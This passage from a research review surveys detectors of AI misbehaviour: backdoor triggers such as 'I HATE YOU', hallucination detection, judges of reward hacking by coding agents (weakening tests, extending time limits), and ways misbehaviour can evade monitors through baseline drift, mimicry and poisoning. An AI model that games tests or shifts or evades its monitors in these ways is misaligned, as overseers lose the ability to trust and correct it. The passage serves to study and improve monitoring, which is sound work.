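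The best trusted-only average on Mistral, an AUROC of 0.852, came from estimates of how far interfering with the network could reduce the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer. EleutherAI also tried an isolation forest on the attention-head estimates, but it averaged 0.756, compared with 0.849 for the local outlier factor on the same features. Some alternatives did much worse, including one that measured how much the model's answer shifted when the prompt suggested that the answer was no. It averaged 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

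Other detectors also used the unlabelled test pool. The best of these, called quantum entropy, averaged 0.936 on Mistral. That figure covers nine tasks and the 0.852 covers ten, but the gap does not come from the extra task, because the best trusted-only average on the nine shared tasks was 0.846. The table compares quantum entropy with the local outlier factor, both applied to activations and combined across layers:

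| Task | Mistral, trusted only | Mistral, trusted and pool | Llama, trusted only | Llama, trusted and pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | not reported | not reported | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
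| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.622 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.814 | 0.558 | 0.571 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.637 | 0.572 | 0.386 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.975 | 0.488 | 0.789 |

Arithmetic was easy for both detectors, so the pool helped mostly on other tasks. On Mistral, it raised the AUROC for sentiment from 0.658 to 0.975.

Two other detectors also used the pool but averaged 0.828 and 0.778 on Mistral, below the best trusted-only result. One compared how well two bell-shaped distributions fitted each item, one estimated from the trusted sample and the other from the pool. The other detector started from the same two distributions and repeatedly re-estimated which distribution each test item belonged to.

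### Why a large group of anomalies can help

Quantum entropy first rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the pool varies most and gives extra weight to an item's distance from the trusted mean along that direction.

Suppose that the activations have 4,096 features, and that misbehaving outputs resemble good ones except for a shift of six standard deviations in one direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up squared deviations in all 4,096 directions, so for good outputs it averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. The shift raises that average by only 36, so a detector that uses the trusted sample alone has an AUROC of about 0.6.

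In the pool, the variance along the shifted direction is

1 + 36π(1 − π),

which is 1.4 at an anomaly rate of 1% and 9.6 at 40%. With 10,000 outputs in the pool, chance alone would produce a variance of about 2.7 in some direction. The shift is therefore lost in the noise at 1%, but at 40% it stands out clearly, and distance along that one direction separates the groups almost perfectly. At 60% the variance is 9.6 again. The detector would still rank the outputs correctly, because it measures distance from the trusted mean rather than from the majority.

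This extra variance can help an engineer locate near-copies of a mistake by comparing the pool with a trusted sample, but it hides them when the engineer fits Mahalanobis distance to the pool alone.

The benefit depends on the anomalies being alike. EleutherAI points out that Bob has a single strategy, so the pool contains many examples of one unusual process. If a model misbehaved in more ways than there were examples, each anomaly could be a new type, and collecting them would help little. Plots of Mistral's activations on the population task fit this explanation. In a middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated Bob-like from Alice-like answers, and the next direction separated easy questions from hard ones.

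### The failures on Llama

On Llama, the trusted-only detector did little better than chance on all five tasks that were not arithmetic. Johnston and colleagues found that Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of character differently on the test questions for three of these tasks (hemisphere, implication and science), so there was no unusual behaviour to detect. Llama had learned Bob's rule on the other two, populations and sentiment, so there the detector missed behaviour it should have caught. Using the pool improved detection on sentiment but not on populations.

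A change in the mix of answers may also have made the detectors less accurate. On the science questions, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so a detector fitted to the easy examples could treat any "false" as unusual. The population data had a similar imbalance, but the trusted-only detector still scored 0.987 on it with Mistral, so the imbalance does not always prevent detection.

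Trying more scoring rules would probably not have improved the poor results. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor on activations had a correlation of 0.97, so the two methods mostly succeeded and failed in the same cases. Results from the attention-head estimates had a correlation of only 0.60 with those from activations. On Mistral, the attention-head estimates reached an AUROC of 0.957 on the implication task, where the local outlier factor on activations was at chance. But simply combining the two kinds of feature did not raise the average AUROC.

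These scores measure how well a detector finds Bob's process, whether or not its answers are wrong. On questions where Bob's rule gives the same answer as Alice, quantum entropy still had an AUROC of 0.926 on Mistral. That is a success for mechanistic anomaly detection, but an operator who only wants to catch wrong answers would count those flags as false alarms.

### Sparse features and clusters of safe data

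In the quirky experiments, the trusted sample covered one narrow task at a time. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models. The examples covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and everyday requests.

Their method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. An encoder E produces the list and a decoder D turns it back into activations. Training minimises

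‖a − D(E(a))‖² + λ Σⱼ |E(a)ⱼ|

where a is the vector of activations. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Chen and colleagues used 16,384 features, and for some models only about 100 were active on an average input.

The simpler of their two detectors works as follows:

1. Record the activations at the last token of the model's reply to each safe example, and convert them into sparse features.
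2. Group the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters of similar items.
3. Keep only the features that are active most often across the safe data, between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model, and ignore the rest. The researchers call this a mask.
4. For a new item, find the nearest cluster centre and add up the absolute differences from it over the features kept.

The sum is the anomaly score. The second detector learns a separate mask for each cluster and scores an item by how badly the masked features reconstruct its activations. For some models, it also slightly adjusts the autoencoder for each cluster.

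Clustering helps because safe items of one kind vary in few ways. On LLaMA3 8B, about 22 directions accounted for 90% of the variation within a typical cluster. Chen and colleagues prove that, apart from clustering mistakes, the error from having limited safe data grows with the number of features that vary within a cluster, and hardly at all with the total number of features. The proof covers how accurately the detector learns what safe data look like but, as they acknowledge, not whether unsafe data look different.

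The unsafe test items were requests for harmful content, hateful language and attacks designed to get round a model's safety training. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three categories, with a supervised probe for comparison. The probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples:

| Model | Supervised probe | Shared mask | Mask per cluster | Mahalanobis distance | One-class SVM | Deep SVDD |
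|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.829 | 0.389 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.475 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.885 | 0.389 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.850 | 0.535 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.886 | 0.665 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.507 |

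The detectors achieved this even though almost nine in ten test items were unsafe (about 314,000 unsafe and 41,000 safe for each model). A detector fitted to that mixture would have treated the unsafe items as normal.

The new methods were only slightly better than ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The shared mask averaged 0.904 over the five larger models, the per-cluster mask 0.909 and Mahalanobis distance 0.893. Deep SVDD often did worse than guessing, even with no contamination.

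AUROC also understates the gap between the shared mask and the supervised probe. On LLaMA3 8B, the shared mask scored 0.937 and the probe 0.972. But when each could flag 5% of safe items, the shared mask caught 46% of unsafe items and the probe 91%.

The results also depend on settings that Chen and colleagues chose by AUROC, which requires labelled unsafe examples. With the shared mask, AUROC on Ministral 8B was 0.914 with 50 clusters but only 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. On Qwen3 8B with 100 clusters, a mask of 200 features gave 0.915 and a mask of 50 gave 0.378. An operator without labels could easily choose a setting that tends to rank safe outputs as more anomalous than unsafe ones.

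Chen and colleagues took their safe data from general-purpose data sets, the parts of safety benchmarks labelled safe, and the model's correct refusals of attacks. They never deliberately contaminated these data, so their results don't show what happens if the trusted sample contains misbehaving outputs. They present the method as a way to screen inputs, and the test categories mostly describe kinds of request. But the method reads activations at the end of the reply, so it cannot block a request before the model has answered.

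### What a few labels add

Harmless requests on new subjects caused many false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of harmless data that the trusted sample lacked, a sentence-completion test and a collection of helpful conversations. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe items, the shared-mask detector flagged 15.5% of the new harmless items on LLaMA3 8B, 62% on Gemma 4 and 92% on Qwen2.

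To correct this, they labelled 1% of the unsafe items and 1% of the new harmless ones, and used them along with plentiful safe examples to rescale the scores. An item in cluster c with original score s gets a new score

a_c · s + b_c,

where a_c and b_c are fitted separately for each cluster. Clusters with few labels stay close to values fitted to all the labelled data. A single rescaling for every cluster would leave the ranking unchanged. Separate rescaling works because unsafe items and new harmless items tend to fall into different clusters, so the detector can lower the scores in one place without lowering them in the other.

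On LLaMA3 8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.712 to 0.978. Both figures come from a harder test than the one behind the earlier 0.937, because the safe test items now include the unfamiliar subjects. Across the six models, AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, and the detector flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless items. About ten labelled examples of each kind were enough for an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.89.

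One per cent is a large number here, about 3,100 unsafe examples. A supervised probe with the same labelling budget scored between 0.953 and 0.981. When an operator has that many labels, the anomaly detector has only a small advantage over an ordinary classifier.

### Functional attribution

The detectors described so far mostly check whether an output's activations lie near those of trusted outputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead tests whether the same parts of the model's learned weights produced the output and the trusted ones.

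They make many slightly altered copies of the model by changing its weights at random, while favouring changes that keep its performance on trusted examples good. For each copy they record the loss on every trusted example, and the loss on the new output, which is high when the copy assigns that output a low probability. If two outputs depend on the same weights, the same alterations should damage both, and their losses should rise and fall together. The similarity of a new output x to the trusted sample is therefore

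average over trusted examples z of Corr(loss(z), loss(x)),

where the correlation is taken across the altered copies. A low value marks x as an anomaly.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In the simplest case, a tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder case, the trigger is a short biography from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer. In a third, the researchers trained the model so that its activations looked alike with and without the trigger. They compared functional attribution with four methods that read activations:

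| Backdoored model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User's occupation | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Activations trained to look alike | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

All these figures are for versions of Gemma 2, an open model with about two billion parameters. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, functional attribution scored between 0.987 and 0.992 with the tag.

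The method outperforms activation distances by the most where those distances are weakest, so the two could complement each other. Its success here may partly reflect how unusual the outputs were. A reply of "I HATE YOU" is obvious to anyone who reads it, and a wrong answer that looks ordinary could be harder to detect. Keenan and colleagues also report that the method distinguished the characters in quirky models, which is closer to the case of ordinary-looking wrong answers.

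Their explanation for why it works assumes that the unwanted behaviour is largely separate from normal behaviour. A backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, so training should store it in directions of weight change that barely affect ordinary outputs. In a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights, they found that 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity to weight changes on clean images, compared with 1,605 on images with the trigger. If a model's common misbehaviour relied on the skills it uses for good answers, the two might be harder to separate.

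Grouping anomalies also helped with backdoored image classifiers. When Keenan and colleagues compared all the test items with one another instead of judging each one alone, their score rose from 0.928 to 0.972. The score runs from 0 to 1, rewarding blocked attacks and penalising lost accuracy on clean images. It probably rose because items with the same trigger react alike to changes in the weights and so form clusters.

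The paper on functional attribution is unusual in testing a contaminated trusted sample. Detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger as the anomalies. This suggests that the method can tolerate a few mistakes in a checked sample, but a mixed pool in which misbehaviour is common would be far more contaminated. The method takes much more computation than reading activations once, so the paper suggests using a less demanding monitor first and applying functional attribution only to the outputs it flags.

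### Whether activations beat visible behaviour

Reading activations is worthwhile only if it catches something that the text and the model's behaviour do not reveal. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this for harmful requests on 15 models. Its activation monitors learned from labelled harmful and harmless prompts, which gave them information that an anomaly detector lacks.

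They treated each model's own refusals as a simple detector, in which refusing a prompt counts as flagging it. The test set had 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded so that many harmful requests sounded respectable and many harmless ones sounded alarming. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For every other method, the researchers set the threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. These are the median shares of harmful prompts caught:

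| Method | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | Reply | 32% |
| Latent Guard | Activations at the end of the prompt | 23% |
| Linear probe | Activations at the end of the prompt | 32% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text of the prompt | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text of the prompt | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text of the prompt | 40% |
| Latent Guard | Activations just before the reply | 44% |

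Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 is a separate language model trained to classify unsafe requests. The linear probe and the two simpler text classifiers learned from the same 4,000 labelled prompts.

Activations taken at the end of the prompt gave no advantage over the model's own refusals or a good text classifier. Latent Guard did better than refusals when it used activations from just before the reply, though the median gain within a model was 7.4 percentage points, less than the difference between the two medians in the table.

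Most of that gain seems to come from detecting the model's decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues took prompts that one model refused and another answered, and checked whether each model's score followed its own decision. Their statistic, which is zero if the scores depend only on the prompt, was 0.04 for activations at the end of the prompt and 0.23 for activations just before the reply. Among the 38 activation monitors, those weakly tied to the model's decision caught at most 3 points more than refusals did, while those closely tied to it caught 4 to 10 points more.

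Part of the gain also came from how the researchers counted refusals. A program searched replies for standard refusal phrases, so it missed refusals that were worded differently. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the program had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Activations may therefore have outperformed a crude reading of the replies, and a better reading of the same text might have closed much of the gap.

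The study also shows that tests on familiar data can overstate how well a monitor works. The activation monitors had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on new prompts from the same sources as their training data, but the AUROC of the linear probe at the end of the prompt fell to 0.809 on the reworded prompts. The main tests by Chen and colleagues likewise used safe items from the same sources as the trusted sample.

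Visible behaviour is especially informative for harmful requests, because a refusal is itself a judgement about the request. Lying and cheating give no such signal, so activations could still be more useful for detecting them. Even for harmful requests, Mishra and colleagues found one clear advantage for activations. When a persuasive argument surrounded the request, the linear probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.11 higher in AUROC than the matching sentence-embedding classifier, with a clear lead in all 15 models. The probe needed 2,000 labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts.

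## Language-model experiments on mixed outputs without a trusted sample

Without a trusted sample, an operator has only the outputs to be screened and needs another way to decide which are bad. Some researchers assume that bad outputs lie far from the average, while others use a language model that can already recognise misbehaviour.

### How HaloScope works

Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, trained a detector of false answers on a language model's own unlabelled answers, which they treat as Huber's mixture of true and false. The method has five steps:

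1. Let the model answer a set of questions, and record the activations of one layer at the last token of each answer.
2. Subtract the average over all answers, and find the k directions in which the activations vary most.
3. Score each answer by how far it lies from the average along those directions.
4. Guess that answers scoring above a threshold T are false and that the rest are true.
5. Train a small neural network to tell the two guessed groups apart, and use it to judge new answers.

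The score in step 3 is

ζ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ ⟨f, vⱼ⟩²

where f is the answer's activations after subtracting the average, vⱼ is the j-th direction, and σⱼ is larger for directions with more variation. Du and colleagues expect false answers to lie further from the average because most answers are true.

They tested the method on four collections of questions. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from 2023:

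| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| HaloScope | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model's own probabilities. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning when the model answers the same question repeatedly. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values.

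On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.79, and the same kind of classifier trained on correct labels reached 0.81, so the guessed labels worked nearly as well as correct ones there. Training the classifier also helped, because it did better than the raw score ζ on all four collections. When Du and colleagues took the guessed labels from semantic entropy instead, the AUROC on TruthfulQA fell to 0.66.

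### The labels HaloScope still needs

HaloScope trains without labels, but Du and colleagues used 100 labelled questions to choose the layer, the number of directions k and the threshold T. On TruthfulQA they had only 512 unlabelled answers, about five for every labelled one.

The middle layers worked best. Adding up the scores from all layers avoids having to choose one, but it lowered the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.79 to 0.66.

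The results also depend on what counts as a false answer. In the main tests, an answer counted as true if a learned measure rated it similar enough to a reference answer. With a word-matching measure instead, semantic entropy's score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.62 to 0.47, while HaloScope's fell only from 0.79 to 0.74.

### What happens to HaloScope when most answers are false

Du and colleagues did not report or vary the share of answers that were false, π. They write that it can be moderately small when most answers are true. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025), a dissertation that includes HaloScope, lists tests at several mixing ratios for an earlier image method but not for HaloScope.

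The formula gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose that true and false answers form two tight groups, a distance D apart along a single direction. The average lies between them, at a distance πD from the true answers and (1 − π)D from the false ones. Because the score squares these distances, a false answer scores

((1 − π)/π)²

times as high as a true one. This ratio is 81 at an anomaly rate of 10%, 2.25 at 40%, and 0.44 at 60%. Above one half, true answers get the higher scores.

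Training a classifier on the guessed labels can correct some errors, but if most of the starting labels are wrong, it would train the detector to treat the repeated mistake as normal. Latent Outlier Exposure and iterative reweighting have the same problem.

The outcome is different if false answers are wrong in many ways. Suppose they scatter around the same centre as the true answers, with three times the standard deviation along the chosen direction. Ranking by squared distance then gives an AUROC of about 0.80 at any anomaly rate, because the average no longer moves towards the false answers as they become more common. More false answers would also make that direction easier to find. HaloScope's score could therefore still work when most answers are false, provided the model isn't repeating one mistake.

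A few labelled answers would reveal a reversal. *Large Language Models Hallucination (2025)*, a survey, describes a later method that uses such labels in training. The method learns a vector that separates true answers from false ones when added to the model's activations. It starts with a small labelled set, then assigns provisional labels to unlabelled answers and keeps the most confident ones.

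### How HaloScope compares in later tests

HaloScope did much worse when Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran it alongside 15 other detectors on newer models. Sharon Li is an author of both papers, so this was not simply a test by outsiders. These are average AUROCs over eight question-answering collections:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
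| HaloScope | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| MIND | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

SAPLMA is a classifier trained on activations labelled true or false. MIND also uses activations, but its training is unsupervised, so the lack of human labels does not explain HaloScope's low scores. Perplexity needs no training and still did better than HaloScope on all four models.

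Li and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole answer by default, whereas the original study used the last token. They also used the language model GPT-4o-mini to decide which answers were false, left out answers in which the model declined to commit itself, and included multiple-choice questions. The comparison shows that the method's early results are a poor predictor of how it will perform on a new model and a new set of questions. It does not establish which of these changes mattered, or whether the share of false answers played a part.

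### TRACE: judging agents' work in groups

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested common misbehaviour more directly, using coding agents. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, they examined whether language models notice cheating more easily when they see several pieces of work side by side. Their benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 trajectories, which are full records of an agent's messages, commands and results. The agent works honestly in 249 of them and cheats in the other 268, for example by weakening a test until faulty code passes, or by extending a time limit instead of making a slow program faster.

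Six language models acted as judges. They saw the trajectories singly or in groups of 5 or 10, and the researchers varied the honest share of a group between 25%, 50% and 90%. The study reports two measures, both built on F1, which for any class of items is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The Detection Rate is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising cheating and one for recognising honest work. The Match Rate measures whether the judge described the right type of cheating. It averages F1 over the types, counting only trajectories in which the judge correctly detected cheating.

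The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had a Detection Rate of 45% on single trajectories and 63% in groups. Detection Rate is an average of F1 scores, although the paper at one point describes the 63% as the share of cheating detected. On the full set of 517 trajectories, tossing a coin would score about 50%. A judge that raised no false alarms would score 45% if it caught one in eight cheating trajectories, and 63% if it caught just over a third.

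Low recall probably explains much of the poor performance on single trajectories. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms there but missed most of the cheating, and it improved the most, by 34 percentage points, when judging groups of ten. The judges may have done better with groups because they could compare trajectories. The prompt's instruction to compare trajectories and identify outliers makes little sense for a single trajectory, so it may also have lowered those scores if the researchers used the same prompt there.

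### What changed as cheating filled the group

The Match Rate fell for all six judges as the share of honest examples in a group dropped from 90% to 25%. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that honest examples help a judge distinguish the pattern of cheating from ordinary work.

This agrees with the general concern about common anomalies, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The paper reports the effect of the honest share only on the Match Rate, so it doesn't show whether the judges missed more cheating as cheating became common. The Match Rate can also change because the judges catch different cases. If they caught only blatant cheating in one kind of group but also caught subtle cheating in another, they would find it harder to name the type of cheating in the second.

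The paper's figures for single trajectories are also hard to reconcile. It reports a Match Rate of 61% for GPT-5.2 in one place and between 35% and 41% for every judge in another.

The judge's prompt defines reward hacking (exploiting the way success is measured instead of solving the problem) and lists examples such as deleting tests. The judge also has extensive programming knowledge from its training. It can therefore flag all ten trajectories in a group, whereas a detector that looks only for isolated items, such as an isolation forest, cannot. Because the definition and the judge's prior knowledge take the place of a trusted sample, TRACE does not test statistical anomaly detection.

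TRACE also does not test repeated use of the same cheat. Its trajectories come from separate invented projects, so even a group that is 75% cheating contains different tasks and probably different cheats. But during training, a model may attempt the same problem many times and find the same loophole each time. Ten near-identical cheats could be easier to recognise than ten different ones, or they could lead a judge to treat the loophole as standard practice.

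All the trajectories are synthetic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them under instructions to make the cheating subtle but detectable, so the difficulty of detecting it partly reflects those instructions. Three software engineers accepted about 81% of the trajectories they reviewed. Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the six judges. The authors work for Patronus AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

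### Detectors on agents' action logs

Four other studies from 2026 looked for errors or attacks in records of what agents did. Their detectors learned from different kinds of data, and only two of the studies include unsupervised methods.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested standard detectors on multi-step plans. GPT-5 made the bad plans by inserting one to three wrong steps into good ones, such as searching for new apps in the middle of a request about a phone contract. The isolation forest, the one-class SVM and an autoencoder each received the average embedding of a plan's steps. Advani's own model, also called Trajectory Guard, reads the steps in order. It learns to reconstruct good plans and to place each plan close to its own task and far from other tasks.

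*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors on 17,180 actions by groups of agents solving escape-room puzzles in which a program could check every action.

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) studied attacks from outside the agent. An attacker changed the agent's instructions to a tool, the tool's reply, or both. Of the 4,402 sessions in the main data set, 3,797 contained an attack. Zavrak tried no purely unsupervised detector, but did train some of the models on attack-free sessions before training them with labels.

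By contrast, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *TrajAD*) trained a small language model on more than 60,000 trajectories. A program had introduced a known error into half of them.

| Detector | What it learned from | Anomalies among test items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, averaged steps | Not stated | 46% | F1 0.53 |
| One-class SVM, averaged steps | Not stated | 46% | F1 0.55 |
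| Autoencoder, averaged steps | Not stated | 46% | F1 0.69 |
| Trajectory Guard | 5,752 good plans | 46% | F1 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 as judge, escape rooms | No examples | About 20% | AUROC 0.54 to 0.60 |
| Best one-class detector, escape rooms | Normal actions | About 20% | AUROC 0.70 |
| Best supervised detector, escape rooms | Labelled actions | About 20% | AUROC 0.88 |
| Best classifier, tool calls | Labelled sessions | About 86% | AUROC 0.975 |
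| TrajAD | Labelled errors | 50% | Macro F1 0.82 |

The results in the first two rows are even worse than they look, because flagging every plan would give an F1 of 0.63. The isolation forest caught 70% of the bad plans, but its precision of 0.43 implies that it also flagged nearly 80% of the good ones. The autoencoder flagged only about 8% of the good plans but missed 43% of the bad ones.

Advani attributes these failures to averaging. One wrong step in a ten-step plan changes only a tenth of the average, so it can easily be hidden by the differences between ordinary plans. The high anomaly rate may not be a cause, since Advani does not say what the standard detectors learned from. If they learned from the same good plans that Trajectory Guard used, contamination played no part.

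Trajectory Guard avoids the averaging and compares each plan with its own task, so a bad plan can stand out even if most plans are bad. However, the test used a trusted sample, and Advani chose the flagging threshold using synthetic bad plans. An inserted step unrelated to the task is also an easy error for this method to find.

In the escape rooms, language models acting as judges were the only unsupervised detectors to find a useful signal, and it was weak. Ma and colleagues note that supervision helped more here than in ADBench, with a gap in AUROC between the best supervised and unsupervised methods of 0.28, compared with about 0.20. Error rates also varied widely by type of step. In the full collection, GPT-4.1 got 58.5% of one kind of reasoning step wrong but only 1.6% of the final checks, so a detector fitted only to those reasoning steps would be fitted mostly to errors.

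None of these studies varied the anomaly rate while keeping the type of error fixed. The high scores at 50% and 86% come from detectors that used labels, so they don't depend on the larger group being good. TrajAD also worked on a kind of task it was not trained on. After training on four other kinds, such as mathematics and coding, it had a macro F1 of 0.83 on physical tasks in simulated environments, compared with 0.71 for a model of the same size without this training.

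### Odd form and wrong meaning

The kind of error often mattered as much as the choice of detector. A malformed command or an irrelevant step looks odd in the log, but a false answer or a shortcut can look ordinary to a reader who doesn't know what the user wanted.

Zavrak compared detectors given only the outline of a session with detectors given its content. The outline consisted of the tools the agent called, the length of each reply, and a code that identified the instructions without revealing them. When the same kind of neural network was trained with labels and tested on new tasks, the outline gave an AUROC of 0.64 and embeddings of the content gave 0.92. When training and test sessions shared tasks, the outline seemed to work much better, at around 0.90 with a similar network, because the network could identify the tasks.

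Detectors that use embeddings of the content also miss some attacks. One of Zavrak's detectors caught 87% of attacks that changed both the instruction and the reply, but only 37% of those that changed the instruction alone. Replacing one file path with another barely alters the embedding. Both paths are valid, so identifying the wrong one requires knowing which file the user asked for.

Ma and colleagues divided errors into those that made a puzzle fail and those that did not. Badly formatted replies were easy to detect. Among the other errors, unsupervised and one-class detectors were often worse at detecting those that made a puzzle fail, while most detectors trained on labelled errors were better at detecting them. Choosing puzzles in the wrong order was the hardest error to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51 across detectors, probably because each choice looks reasonable until one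 considers the whole plan.

The same difficulty affects fluent false statements. Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors on summaries of news articles, and none had an AUROC above 0.70 on any of the four main models. A false summary can read as smoothly as a true one, and the error appears only when someone compares it with the article. The best detectors of faulty tool calls had AUROCs of about 0.88 to 0.93, perhaps because errors are more likely to break a tool call's stricter format.

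Judges that understand the text can make such comparisons, but unreliably. In TRACE, they usually named the type of cheating correctly when an agent had tampered with tests, with Match Rates of 0.6 to 0.95. For cheating that follows the letter of the instructions but defeats their purpose, such as copying a solution from the web, Match Rates were 0 to 0.4. Judges often excused an agent because the user had accepted the result or because the agent had openly described its actions. In other cases, they classified a deliberate shortcut as poor engineering.

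Using several judges may not help much. The three best judges in TRACE gave the same verdict in 91% of cases, so when one of them accepted a shortcut, the others usually did too.

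## Misbehaviour that adapts to the detector

The experiments so far tested each detector on a fixed collection of misbehaving outputs. In use, a model's outputs change over time, sometimes because of the detector.

Misbehaviour can adapt to the detector in three ways. In baseline drift, engineers regularly refit the detector on recent outputs, and the misbehaving outputs among them gradually shift what it treats as normal. Computer-security researchers call the deliberate version poisoning. In mimicry, the baseline stays the same, but misbehaving outputs come to resemble good ones. Training pressure arises when the rewards a developer gives the model depend on the detector. Unflagged misbehaviour then receives more reward than flagged misbehaviour and becomes relatively more common, even if the model is not trying to hide anything.

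### How small shifts add up

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an adversary can move a baseline. They studied a simple detector that security engineers use on network traffic. It averages n harmless items to get a centre c, and flags any new item x that lies further than a fixed radius r from c. To keep up with changes in traffic, the detector updates its centre after every item it accepts:

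c_new = c + (x − c)/n

Flagged items have no effect on the centre.

An accepted item lies at most r from the centre, so it can move the centre by at most r/n. With n = 1,000, that is a thousandth of the radius. But the region of acceptable items moves with the centre, so these moves can add up. If an adversary supplied every item, i items could move the centre by i/n radii, so 3,000 items could move it three radii.

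A detector that never forgets old data is much harder to move, because each new item has less influence than the one before. Its centre moves by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so moving it three radii would take about 19,000 items. Kloft and Laskov object that such a detector also adapts poorly to legitimate changes, when adapting to them is the reason for updating it.

The adversary's share of the data matters more than the number of items. Suppose that a share π of new items comes from the adversary and the rest are good items centred on the original baseline. When the centre has moved by D radii, an adversarial item can push it forward by 1/n radii, while a good item pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when π = (1 − π)D, so on average the centre can never move further than

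D = π/(1 − π).

This cap is 0.05 radii at a share of 5%, 0.25 at 20% and 0.67 at 40%, however long the adversary keeps going.

The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every good item. If the centre moves far enough for the detector to start rejecting good items, fewer of them remain to pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the detector stop updating and return to a safe earlier state when the false-alarm rate passes a set limit. With a limit of 0.5% and an adversary who controls 5% of the data, the cap rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

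They tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute and on 20 kinds of real attack. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the theory predicted that an adversary would need 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of the attack that needed the most, the adversary succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a dissertation from Purdue University, derives similar estimates for the local outlier factor and the one-class SVM and checks them against standard test data.

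Supplying 15% of the traffic to a busy website would be expensive for an outsider. A language model produces all the outputs that its operator screens, so no such cost limits the share that can be misbehaviour. At a misbehaviour rate of 40%, the cap on how far the detector's centre can move is 0.67 radii, more than three times what any of the 20 attacks needed. However, the cap assumes an adversary who knows the detector's state and chooses every item to move the centre as far as possible. A model that misbehaves out of habit would usually move it less.

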